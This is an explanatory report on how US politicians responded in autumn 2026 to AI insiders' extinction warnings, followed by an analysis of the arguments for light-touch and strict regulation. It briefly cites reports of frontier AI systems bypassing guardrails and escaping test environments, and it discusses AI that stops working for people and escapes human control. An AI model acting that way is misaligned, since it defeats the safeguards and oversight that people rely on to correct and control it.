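Trump gave his first answer on Thursday 10 September as he left Dallas, where Republicans had held a midterm convention. A reporter asked whether he was concerned that AI could lead to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied, according to *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in Business Standard. He worried that the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it failed to win at AI, and he put the American lead over China at about a year. On the sidelines of the convention that week, he had also met Altman, who took the danger seriously.

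Congressional leaders showed little urgency. The House had four more working days before the election, and Johnson planned to use some of that time for a bill on data centres. Many Democrats were already talking about 2027. Joe Morelle of New York told Solender that AI should be a top priority "in the next Congress". Greg Landsman of Ohio called the issue "so straightforward" compared with the federal deficit, because even the industry wanted to be regulated. His view was optimistic, because his colleagues' proposals had little in common.

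One senior Democrat, a ranking member (the minority party's leader on a committee), did not believe the warning. "I think he's wrong", the lawmaker said of Coxon, adding that people who bring extreme predictions to Congress usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker still thought Congress needed to understand AI better, and liked the idea of a select committee partly because it would spare the lawmaker's staff the work. The ranking member would speak only anonymously, while Republicans were dismissing the warnings under their own names. Such doubts may have become awkward for a Democrat to voice, though one lawmaker's anonymity is weak evidence of that.

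### The Sunday interviews

After Amodei called for a slowdown on Saturday 12 September, politicians could no longer treat the warning as the opinion of a few worried employees. Sacks, who had left the White House, replied late that night that the labs should slow themselves down. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic thought frontier AI was advancing too fast, they did not need the federal government to hold back their competitors too.

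Johnson made much the same argument in two television interviews the next morning. On NBC's *Meet the Press*, he said he would recall the House to vote on AI regulation "if we had a solution", as Phifer (2026) reported in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*. He wanted some safety measures to ensure that AI "doesn't run away", but he thought that losing the American edge over China would itself threaten national security. He was blunter on CNN, saying "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us", as Murphy (2026) reported in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. He also said that if the people pushing the frontier wanted to slow down, "that's fine". He told both programmes that he would like to bring Trump, members of Congress and the heads of the labs into one meeting.

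He also argued against moving quickly for reasons unrelated to China. The companies, he said, "all have very different ideas on what the guardrails should be", and Congress was less qualified than they were to know the details. The first point was largely right, even though rival chief executives had endorsed the same essay the day before. They had agreed that development should slow, but not on a law. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported the next day that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical, fearing that the result would let the industry police itself.

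Johnson would call a vote only once somebody had a solution, and he wanted the companies to lead in finding it. That left the House with nothing to vote on unless the labs first agreed on rules for themselves.

Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, appeared on ABC's *This Week* that morning. ABC News' *'This Week' Transcript 9-13-26* (2026) also lists Coxon as a guest. Jeffries wanted "decisive action now so that we can slow down", and cited the chief executives' admission that the pace was too fast. He named no rule to achieve this, and said that House Democrats would meet on Tuesday to discuss AI. He had not yet decided whether to set up a select committee if his party won the House.

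Other Democrats were pressing in the same direction. Jon Ossoff, defending a Senate seat in Georgia, told a rally on Sunday that people felt dread at "the crushing weakness of our politics against the massive stakes of our times". Basu, citing *The New York Times*, wrote that Barack Obama was privately urging the party to make AI a top priority. Obama also wanted Democrats who hoped to run for president to develop a "very clear plan", according to *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

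Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan and an ally of Trump, sounded more like Jeffries than like Johnson. He said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. In Dallas, Trump had already dismissed the extinction warnings, so Rogers was knowingly disagreeing with the president, though Trump had not yet used the word "hoax".

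Trump was in Ireland that Sunday. He blamed the warnings on "very negative forces" (CNA, *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI*, 2026) and said that these forces were raising things "that won't happen". He summed up the stakes as "Whoever wins AI wins." Basu pointed out that it was unclear whom Trump meant, since the calls to slow down were now coming from the leaders of America's foremost AI labs.

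### Trump calls it a hoax

On Monday 14 September Trump wrote in a series of posts that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a "HOAX", and called himself the "Hoax Buster". The Associated Press account, ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), quotes another post: "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers". He added that only China was happy about it. He suggested that the people who wanted guardrails had also warned about climate change, which he calls a hoax too. He said that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country already had one.

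Two of Trump's other claims are hard to reconcile with the word "hoax". He wrote that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. The government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk. Trump was therefore taking credit for restraining a frontier lab on the same day that he denied any need to do so. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a jibe at their business sense, but a listener could equally conclude that executives who ask for rules that would hurt them probably mean what they say.

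That day Trump called Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was recording a podcast. Huang put him on speaker, and the two agreed there was too much alarmism about AI.

Johnson defended the president on Tuesday, 49 days before the election. "A catastrophe is created, the media gets spun up," he said. According to Johnson, the president meant only that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". That is a much smaller claim than Trump's, and it is compatible with Hubinger's estimate. Trump had dismissed extinction and "all other things bad", a phrase that on a plain reading includes cyberattacks and biological weapons.

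House Democrats held their private meeting the same day, and on Wednesday Sanders hosted an expert briefing for his Senate colleagues. Sanders and Bannon were both due to speak at an AI conference in Washington on Tuesday. The House then left for the campaign. It had passed the bill on data centres' electricity costs but nothing on the dangers Coxon had described. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive, had told the Associated Press about Congress.

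### Republicans who disagreed with the president

More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told MS NOW (formerly MSNBC) that they took the risks of AI seriously, which the channel called "an unusually broad break with Trump". Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) relayed their comments. "It's not a hoax," said Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had cast the only vote to keep the ban on state AI laws in 2025. He said anyone telling the president otherwise should look at what Anthropic and other leading companies had seen. Ralph Norman of South Carolina did not regard the concerns as a hoax either, and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey said lawmakers should not be "cavalier".

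Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana came closest to the insiders' own account. He spoke of "The Terminator risk", meaning that AI systems might become something like an independent species that did not share human values and no longer worked for people. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota objected instead that Trump's stance was "the least popular position in America", a judgement about voters that he could have made without believing that AI is dangerous.

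Josh Hawley of Missouri and Nick Langworthy of New York argued that Congress had a legitimate role in regulating AI. Hawley had gone further than any other Republican. In the week of Coxon's post, he opened an investigation into OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, which Basu described as an inquiry into AI's "existential risk". He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had also introduced a bill to create a federal programme for evaluating advanced AI systems.

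These interviews are good evidence that some Republicans disagreed with Trump and were willing to say so on the record. Contradicting the president is risky for a Republican politician, so named criticism is stronger evidence than anonymous criticism. Tillis risked less than the others because he was not running again. The interviews can't show how common the view was. A dozen or so members is about 5% of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress. Reporters look for disagreement, and members who agree with the president or would prefer to avoid the subject can decline to answer. Rejecting the word "hoax" also doesn't commit anyone to a vote. MS NOW found that even Republicans who were sure their party should not adopt Trump's position struggled to say what its position ought to be.

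The same limits apply to interviews that point the other way. Five days after relaying the MS NOW report, the left-leaning site Raw Story published interviews of its own. *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) presents Republicans who thought the warnings were a way to make money. Cruz saw "rent-seeking by giant companies", meaning they wanted profits from favourable rules rather than from better products. He said they were asking the government to "lock us into market dominance". Rick Scott of Florida recalled that when he was governor, people who asked him for regulation had really wanted no competition. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were "generating their own demand for future security products".

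Cruz and Trump had both rejected the executives' request, for conflicting reasons. Cruz thought regulation would protect the big AI companies from competition, while Trump thought it would bankrupt them. Budd suspected the companies' motives but did not dismiss the danger. He opposed slowing down because China was not slowing down, but he wanted to make sure the companies were putting their engineering effort into safety. Scott doubted that Congress would act. A week earlier, he had asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" after listing other things Congress had failed to do, such as passing a budget.

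Scott also said that people with families should not be building something that would kill their families. Some insiders do act inconsistently in this way, but the criticism doesn't apply to Coxon, who had quit.

### The White House meeting

Trump held to his position, insisting on Monday 21 September that "robots" would not be attacking people any time soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). But he agreed to hold the meeting Johnson had been asking for, and it took place at the White House on 29 September.

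Johnson had spent the two weeks before the meeting turning down requests to recall the House, saying that lawmakers had nothing ready to pass. On the eve of the meeting, he said that only Trump had the "gravitas" to bring the companies together. Nichols (2026) observed in *Johnson's mega-meeting* that events were making it harder to leave safety to the companies. Axios had just reported that AI companies were looking into tens of thousands of incidents in which frontier AI had, for example, bypassed guardrails or escaped its test environment. The day before Johnson went to the White House to promote self-regulation, Florida's Republican attorney general was seeking a temporary injunction against OpenAI and ChatGPT, arguing that the company could not regulate itself.

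Johnson told CNBC that morning, when asked about guardrails, "I hope it's voluntary," according to Political Wire's *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are ‘Voluntary’* (2026). He thought the companies could "see the handwriting on the wall" and wanted to reassure investors and the public. After the meeting, Trump called for "tremendous self-regulation", as quoted in Raw Story's *Trump baffles with 'tremendous' claim after existential warning about AI* (2026). The companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

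Johnson thought the gathering would "go down as one of the most historic" ever held in the building (Turton, 2026, *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*). He reported "great agreement in the room", although two weeks earlier he had seen no consensus among the labs. One likely reason for the change is that the accord was not binding, and companies that disagree about a law can still sign a statement of principles. Johnson said Congress had not acted sooner because the labs had moved so far ahead that much of the work on principles produced by bipartisan groups in both the House and the Senate in 2024 was obsolete. He said Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" and deliberate further.

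Trump never reconciled the accord with his posts. Wilkins (2026), in *Trump Handlers Cut Event When He Gets Asked an Extremely Awkward AI*, reported on 30 September that the president had abruptly ended a press session when a reporter began to challenge him about having called rogue AI a hoax. In three weeks he had gone from having no concerns to hosting a meeting about safety, but he had not changed his position on whether the law should require anything of the companies.

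### Five kinds of answer

The replies fall into five types, although some politicians gave more than one.

| Answer | Republicans | Democrats and allies |
|---|---|---|
| Denial: the predicted catastrophe will not happen | Trump | The unnamed ranking member |
| Belief with delay: there is a danger, but Congress should wait or study it first | Johnson, Moran | Morelle, Gallego |
| Belief with narrow rules: require tests, reports or a means of shutting systems down | Hawley, Thune, Moran | Blumenthal, Klobuchar, Lieu, Van Hollen |
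| Belief with a ban: stop some kinds of AI development by law | None of those quoted above; Rogers wanted a slowdown | Sanders, Casar |
| Distrust of the messenger: the people giving the warning have a motive or lack credibility | Cruz, Scott, Budd, Sacks | The unnamed ranking member |

The two parties agreed most clearly on narrow rules. Three of the plans had sponsors from both parties: Hawley with Blumenthal, Thune with Klobuchar, and Moran with Lieu. A Republican can support one of these plans without sharing Coxon's view of the odds, because testing and a kill switch also make sense against smaller dangers.

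Both columns include denials, but Trump's matters much more. He leads his party, can veto bills, and denied that AI posed any danger worth regulating. The ranking member was a single Democrat who would not be named and who denied only Coxon's prediction.

Delay also meant something different in each party. Johnson could have called the House back in September but chose not to. Morelle's party was in the minority and could not have brought a bill to a vote, so his talk of 2027 partly reflected when Democrats might first have the power to act. Gallego's committee would also have postponed binding rules, but it could have compelled companies to give evidence in the meantime.

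No Republican officeholder quoted here supported a ban. Bannon, who holds no office, had called for one in 2025. Rogers wanted development to slow down, which a government could achieve without prohibiting anything.

Members of both parties distrusted the AI companies but drew opposite conclusions about regulation. Cruz suspected that the labs wanted regulation to shut out competitors, so he was wary of it. The Democrats who objected to the Senate Commerce talks suspected that the labs would police themselves, so they wanted tougher terms. A politician's distrust of AI companies is therefore a poor predictor of how much regulation he or she will support.

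### After the election

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and take control in January 2027, so those who had put the issue off until they had a majority will soon have one. *Reason* reported in November that Casar, one of the two sponsors of the strictest proposal, was now giving priority to a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement. Sanders, the other sponsor, hardened his language. *Newsweek* reported that in a Senate speech in early December he called AI a "national emergency" and again demanded a pause and a ban on superintelligence. Casar's shift may be tactical, since a narrower bill is easier to pass, and any bill that reaches the White House before January 2029 will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

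## What are the arguments for light-touch and for strict regulation?

Light-touch regulation relies on existing law, voluntary commitments and companies policing themselves. Strict regulation imposes binding duties before anyone is harmed, from compulsory tests to the ban that Sanders and Casar proposed. A politician can fully accept the insiders' warning and still oppose a particular rule because it may not work or may cost too much. Most of the serious arguments are about whether rules would work and what they would cost, more than about whether AI is dangerous.

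### Does existing law already cover the danger?

David Sacks, who still co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, made the fullest case for relying on existing law. He thinks product liability, which lets people sue a manufacturer over harm from a defective product, already gives AI companies a reason to be careful. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he told the labs to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability. He had earlier accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

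Sacks's worry that approval would replace liability has a precedent. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocks many state-law suits over its safety. Congress could avoid this by stating in an AI law that approval is no defence in court.

凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of his Bloomberg interview, reports that he thinks big AI companies should be held responsible for their models as products, and could face civil or even criminal cases for releasing unsafe ones. He was agreeing with Lina Khan, an unlikely ally who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden. The European Union is extending liability too. Constantin notes that from 9 December it treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a claimant must show a defect and the harm it caused but need not prove carelessness. The EU's AI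 Act, however, also imposes duties before any harm occurs.

Liability works well when a company can afford to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion runs a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the lab can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $10 billion, which gives it a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the damage. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem, and it gets worse as the harm grows. After an extinction there would be no plaintiffs and no courts. Existing law can therefore discourage careless products and many smaller disasters, but it does very little to prevent the outcome Coxon described.

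### Harm that cannot be undone

Regulators made flying safe largely by investigating crashes and changing the rules afterwards. Advocates of strict regulation argue that this method cannot work for extinction or a permanent loss of control, because no humans would be alive, or in control, to change the rules. Congress can end a slowdown that turns out to be unnecessary, so these advocates think it is worth accepting some losses to avoid a mistake that nobody could correct.

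Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chairs the House AI task force, made a milder case for acting soon. He said "The sooner we can act, the better" and that he feared "a Chernobyl moment" (Prior, 2026, *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings*). Engineers learned from Chernobyl, so his comparison supports acting to prevent a large accident rather than one that nobody survives.

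But delay can also do irreversible harm, because people may die of diseases that AI could have helped cure sooner. Amodei, who wants a slowdown, believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delay could also let a dictatorship develop powerful AI first and become dominant, perhaps permanently.

The argument also goes too far if it lets any chance of extinction outweigh every ordinary concern. Nobody can show that a new technology has exactly zero chance of causing disaster, so this rule would require banning a great many things. Irreversibility is a good reason to accept greater sacrifices for a given reduction in risk, but how much greater depends on the size of the reduction.

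### Do lawmakers know enough to write rules?

Ralph Norman, the South Carolina Republican who did not think the danger was a hoax, still opposed acting before the end of the year. "It's too complex a subject," he said, according to Prior's report. "You've got to understand it." Jimmy Patronis, a Florida Republican, doubted that Congress had the expertise to direct an emerging technology, although he thought AI needed a kill switch.

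A rule written too early can regulate the wrong thing. Biden's order, for example, based its threshold on the number of computing operations used to train a model. Developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold can soon miss dangerous models while still covering harmless ones from large companies. Rules are also hard to repeal once companies and officials have organised themselves around them.

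Amodei drew the opposite conclusion from the same mismatch. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, a tree-like creature from *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If Congress takes two years to pass a law and AI changes every few months, legislators who wait until they understand the technology will always be too late. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in 1980. The effects of a new technology are hard to foresee while it is still easy to control, and by the time they are clear, controlling it is hard.

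Congress can write rules that don't require legislators to understand the models. It can make developers test their systems, publish the results and report accidents, and leave the technical details to an agency that can revise them. According to 凤凰网, Sacks himself called standards for transparency and auditing a "good idea" if the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies. It is reasonable to object that putting a particular test or threshold into statute is premature, but that objection is weak against making companies disclose what they already know, because disclosure would give legislators information they lack.

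### Small firms and open models

Compliance costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. A programme of tests and paperwork costing $10 million a year takes a tenth of revenue at a firm that earns $100 million, but a thousandth at one that earns $10 billion. Brad Knott, a North Carolina Republican, told Fox News Digital that keeping AI good for the public requires competition and that "there has to be more than one option".

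Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't monitor how they use it or withdraw a faulty version. A law requiring developers to do either would in practice ban open models.

Legislators can spare small firms by applying a rule only to companies that spend very large sums on training. This doesn't resolve the dispute over open models at the frontier. Developers can't recall a dangerous open model once it is released, which makes a duty to monitor it very burdensome but is also why people want one. Supporters of open models have suspected the leading labs of wanting such models banned. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's reply that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Anthropic did ask for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of another developer's model.

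### Are the warnings a bid for regulatory capture?

Cruz and Knott suspect that the labs want rules that would keep out competitors, and critics on the left say something similar. In *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, Doctorow (2026) argues that the American giants would love to stop fighting each other and be protected from China, and that talk of superintelligence might achieve both. Amodei wants the government to make it legal for competing labs to coordinate on safety. This may require an exemption from antitrust law, which bars rivals from conspiring to limit competition. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

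The suspicion is reasonable, because labs in a race spend enormous sums to keep up with each other, and an agreement to slow down would save them money even if AI were perfectly safe. But a company can also profit from a good rule. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both favoured closing liquor shops on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because it removed the legal competition. The bootleggers' motives are not evidence of whether Sunday closing was a good idea.

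Regulatory capture also explains the chief executives' behaviour better than anyone else's. Hinton left Google before he started warning, and Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated". Coxon had no obvious financial motive, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

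A legislator who fears regulatory capture can check whom each clause burdens. Duties that apply only above a very high level of spending fall on the leading labs, while a general licence with a long application would protect them from smaller competitors. The companies' lobbying is a better guide to their intentions than their essays are.

### Should politicians listen to the builders?

People rarely criticize their own product, so a warning from someone who makes it deserves some attention. American courts apply a similar principle. They normally exclude second-hand statements, but they allow those that badly damaged the speaker's own interests if the speaker can't testify. People who build AI have also seen unreleased models and internal tests that outsiders haven't. Coxon added that executives tone down their fears in public. "This is not a marketing stunt", he wrote in a post reproduced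 in Mok's *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026).

It is less clear that the warning runs against a chief executive's interests, because someone who says a product could end the world is also telling investors that it is extraordinarily powerful. Karpf points out that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market ahead of its share sale. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was evidently not concerned enough to delay the sale. Sincere people can also be wrong. "I think this is becoming a panic," Sacks said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

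None of this is a reason to refuse a hearing, which takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to a rule. A committee with the power to compel evidence could ask for the internal results that AI developers base their fears on, then have people outside the companies examine those results.

### Companies that mark their own work

A company that tests its own model decides what to test, when to stop and how much of the results to publish, and it loses money if the results are bad. Amodei proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies, much as supervisors are embedded in banks, but Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator without that backing can report a problem, but the company still decides what to do about it. Sacks also questioned the independence of METR, the non-profit evaluator that Amodei named as an example.

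The best argument for self-policing is that the labs employ most of the people who understand frontier models, and that competition can spread good habits as well as bad ones. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that help with hiring, such as publishing safety research, but much less so for one that would shorten a company's lead by six months. He admits a tension, because the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

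Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, objects that companies are deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent. Better tests would not answer this objection because, on this view, even a company that assessed the danger perfectly would have no right to impose it on everyone else.

### Why don't frightened labs slow down on their own?

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September. In a post that Constantin quotes, Sacks wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the frontier, and that their simplest way to avoid superintelligence was "to agree not to build it". He told them to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". Troy Downing, a Montana Republican and former research scientist,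 said in Prior's report that anyone "crying gloom and doom" could stop the work in their own shop, "so there's something else going on there".

The usual answer is that a lab that slows down alone loses its position and barely reduces the danger, because its competitors carry on. The invented numbers below illustrate when that answer holds.

Two equally capable labs, A and B, each choose to race or to slow down. If both make the same choice, they split the market and each gets 50 points. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Both labs sincerely believe the insiders' warning and count a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 points. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both race, 8% if only one does and 6% if neither does. A lab's payoff is its share of the market minus the expected loss from catastrophe. If A slows alone, for instance, its payoff is 20 − (0.08 × 1,000) = −60.

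| | B races | B slows |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | A: −50, B: −50 | A: 0, B: −60 |
| **A slows** | A: −60, B: 0 | A: −10, B: −10 |

A does better by racing whether B races (−50 against −60) or slows (0 against −10). B faces the same choice, so both race and end up with −50, although both would have preferred −10. A lab that slows alone removes two percentage points of risk, which is worth 20 points to it, but loses 30 points of market. Downing's inference is therefore mistaken in this case, because a lab can race while fully believing its own warning. Employees of rival companies seem to have seen their situation this way. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed the same July letter, and Willison describes intense competitive pressure as part of their concern.

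The result depends on several assumptions, and Sacks's challenge is stronger under some of the alternatives.

The lab's best choice depends on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. A loss of 1,000 points is only 20 times the value of half the market, which is strangely low for the death of everyone. Above 1,500, slowing alone becomes the better choice, because reducing the risk by two percentage points is worth more than the 30 points the lab gives up. At 50,000, that reduction is worth 1,000 points. A lab that really gave extinction that much weight, and really thought slowing alone would cut the risk by two percentage points, could not use commercial pressure as an excuse for not slowing.

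**Slowing alone may not reduce the risk.** Suppose A is the more careful lab, and that if it slows down, a careless B takes the lead and the overall risk rises from 10% to 11%. A then gets 20 − 110 = −90 by slowing, against −50 by racing, and the more it fears catastrophe, the stronger its reason to race. Coxon attributed this theory to Anthropic's staff, who on this account believe that no rival would be as careful. It is the best defence a sincere lab has, but every lab can believe that it is the most careful, and at most one of them can be right.

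In this example, if racing carried an expected penalty of more than 10 points, each lab would do better by slowing down, whatever the other did. Neither would then pay the penalty, because neither would race. The penalty could be a fine, the loss of customers or, as Sacks hopes, damages in court. But a company can't expect to pay damages for a disaster that destroys it.

**Labs would not need to be compelled to slow down if most of the safety came from the last lab to stop racing.** If the risks were instead 10% when both labs race, 9% when one does and 5% when neither does, a lab racing against a slow rival would get −10, while two slow labs would get 0 each. Each lab would willingly slow down if it were sure the other would too, but it would still race if it expected the other to race. The labs would therefore need only an agreement and a way to check it. Amodei describes his embedded evaluators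 as the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

In that last case Sacks is nearly right that the labs can simply agree, but an agreement among competitors to hold back their products is close to what antitrust law forbids. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reports that the three companies had already been cooperating on safety for several weeks, so they could do some of this without new permission. Sharing safety methods is much easier to defend in court than jointly limiting the pace of development. A cartel would also choose the safest outcome in the table, which is a reason to let a government supervise the agreement.

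Labs have some room to act alone. OpenAI said in August that it would slow work on Astra, and Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead. But labs have little room in a close race. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies defining the course of AI, and the contest between them as too close to call. More competitors would make the problem harder. If ten similar labs shared the same four-point reduction in risk, each would remove only 0.4 points by slowing down. In this example, a lab would gain 4 from that reduction and lose perhaps 30 by slowing down.

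### The race with China

Trump, Johnson and Budd all argued that China would not slow down if the United States did. Their case also assumes that the country with the best AI will gain a decisive military and economic advantage, and that the American lead is small enough to lose. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* supports part of this case. It describes losing the lead as harmful, and more harmful as AI improves, because the newest models could change how countries attack critical systems.

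The same table applies if A is the United States and B is China, but the 30 points then represent security as well as money. Each country races because it fears the other will. No government above them can impose a penalty, and inspectors can't easily get into a rival's military data centres. The collective-action argument therefore supports domestic regulation better than it supports hopes of a treaty.

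The United States is ahead of China, though, by about a year in Trump's estimate. Suppose it slowed down by six months, kept half its lead and lost only 10 points of advantage. The reduction in risk, still worth 20 points, would justify slowing even if China did nothing. If the United States slowed by 18 months and fell behind, it would lose 30 points or more, which would outweigh the reduction in risk. Johnson's objection to a moratorium therefore doesn't apply to every slowdown. The length of the lead also depends on policy. Transformer argues that chips determine who is ahead, and Amodei wants to combine talks with continued limits on chip exports to China. Those limits would give American developers more time, but they might also make China less willing to talk.

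Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues, but thinks advocates of racing have asserted their case more than demonstrated it. He asks what a country would have to lead in, by how much, and how a somewhat better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks how China would react if the United States were about to gain an overwhelming advantage. Most damagingly, he asks why anyone assumes the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant.

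Staying ahead of China makes sense if the main fear is that China would use obedient AI against the United States. But if the main fear is that nobody can control the AI, winning the race gains nothing, and American and Chinese leaders share an interest in avoiding it. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that by treating technological primacy as a matter of national security, the Trump administration can oppose any slowdown as dangerous. Yet the administration has not ruled out cooperation. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei applauded it for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

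### A rule for weighing risk against cost

These arguments concern different parts of one calculation. A government that wants to do the most good on average should adopt a rule if

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance of catastrophe without the rule, r is the share of that risk the rule would remove, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the cost of the rule.

Suppose a law slows AI by one year, and 10 million people die because new medicines arrive later. L is 8 billion lives, roughly everyone alive. The figures below are again only illustrative.

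| | p | r | Lives saved on average (p × r × L) | Cost in lives (C) | Regulate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the extra year would help alignment | 10% | 10% | 80 million | 10 million | Yes |
| Thinks other countries would carry on regardless | 10% | 0.1% | 0.8 million | 10 million | No |
| Doubts the warnings but thinks the law would work well | 1% | 20% | 16 million | 10 million | Yes |

The people in the top two rows both accept Hubinger's lower figure of 10%, but they disagree about the law because they disagree about r. The person in the bottom row thinks catastrophe is a tenth as likely but still supports the law. So persuading a politician that AI might kill everyone may not change their vote.

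With these values for L and C, if p is 2%, a law must remove more than 6.25% of the risk to be worthwhile. If p is 20%, it must remove more than 0.625%. Nobody has measured r for any AI law, so Amodei's hopes for an extra year or two rest on his own estimate of it. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If a rule put less careful developers in the lead, r would be negative and no value of L could justify the rule.

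The formula treats rough guesses as known quantities. It also compares one law with doing nothing, although Congress could start with a cheap rule, learn from it, and then tighten or repeal it. It omits the benefit of preventing smaller disasters, such as the botnet Amodei fears. It counts lives without regard to whose they are or whether those people agreed to the risk, which is Torres's complaint. And it rates a certain loss of 8 million lives and a 0.1% chance of losing everyone as equally bad, though many people would find the second much worse.

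### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics on the left think this calculation concerns the wrong danger. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two fellow researchers replied that the institute was focusing on hypothetical risks while companies were already doing damage. They cited the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted companies to disclose what they had trained their models on and to be held accountable for the results.

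Critics of the extinction warnings argue that legislators have limited time, so a hearing on extinction takes the place of one on biased hiring software or deepfakes. They also argue that the warnings make AI companies seem more important, since people who believe a machine is nearly all-powerful will turn to its makers for protection, and that the warnings shift attention from what those companies do now to what their products might do later.

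Legislators' time is limited, as the House's last few days before the election showed. But attention to a distant danger may draw people towards nearer ones rather than distract from them, and researchers have tested which happens. Many rules, such as independent audits, incident reports and liability for damage, would help with both kinds of danger because they apply to biased models as well as dangerous ones. The conflict is sharper over a development pause, which would stop new models but leave the present ones in use. Critics on the left can also hold both concerns. Torres, for example, attacks the companies for trampling on democracy and also calls the technology extremely dangerous.

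### Which disagreements are about facts?

Several of these disputes have factual answers, even if nobody knows them yet. One is whether China would slow down if America did. Evaluators can check whether tests catch dangerous behaviour, economists can measure what compliance costs small firms, and a court could rule on whether antitrust law allows labs to agree to limit how fast they develop AI. The chance of catastrophe is also a factual question, though it may be the hardest to settle in advance.

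Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had perfect information. L is far larger for someone who counts the future generations that extinction would prevent, and to that person even the 0.1% reduction in the second row could justify regulation. People also disagree about how many of today's patients should wait for a cure to make everyone a little safer, whether a company may impose a small risk of death on people who never agreed to it, and how much power to trust the state with. When the evidence is poor, they must also decide which side has the burden of proof. Johnson would leave companies free until somebody has a solution, while Sanders would stop them from building superintelligence.

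The China argument mixes both kinds of disagreement. It depends on a factual question about how long the American lead would last and a judgment about how much extra danger to accept to keep it. Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax is about p. Johnson and Budd conceded some danger, and their main objections were about the benefits and drawbacks of a slowdown, so better evidence about the models alone would not resolve them.

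## Which rules were proposed in Washington, and what became of them?

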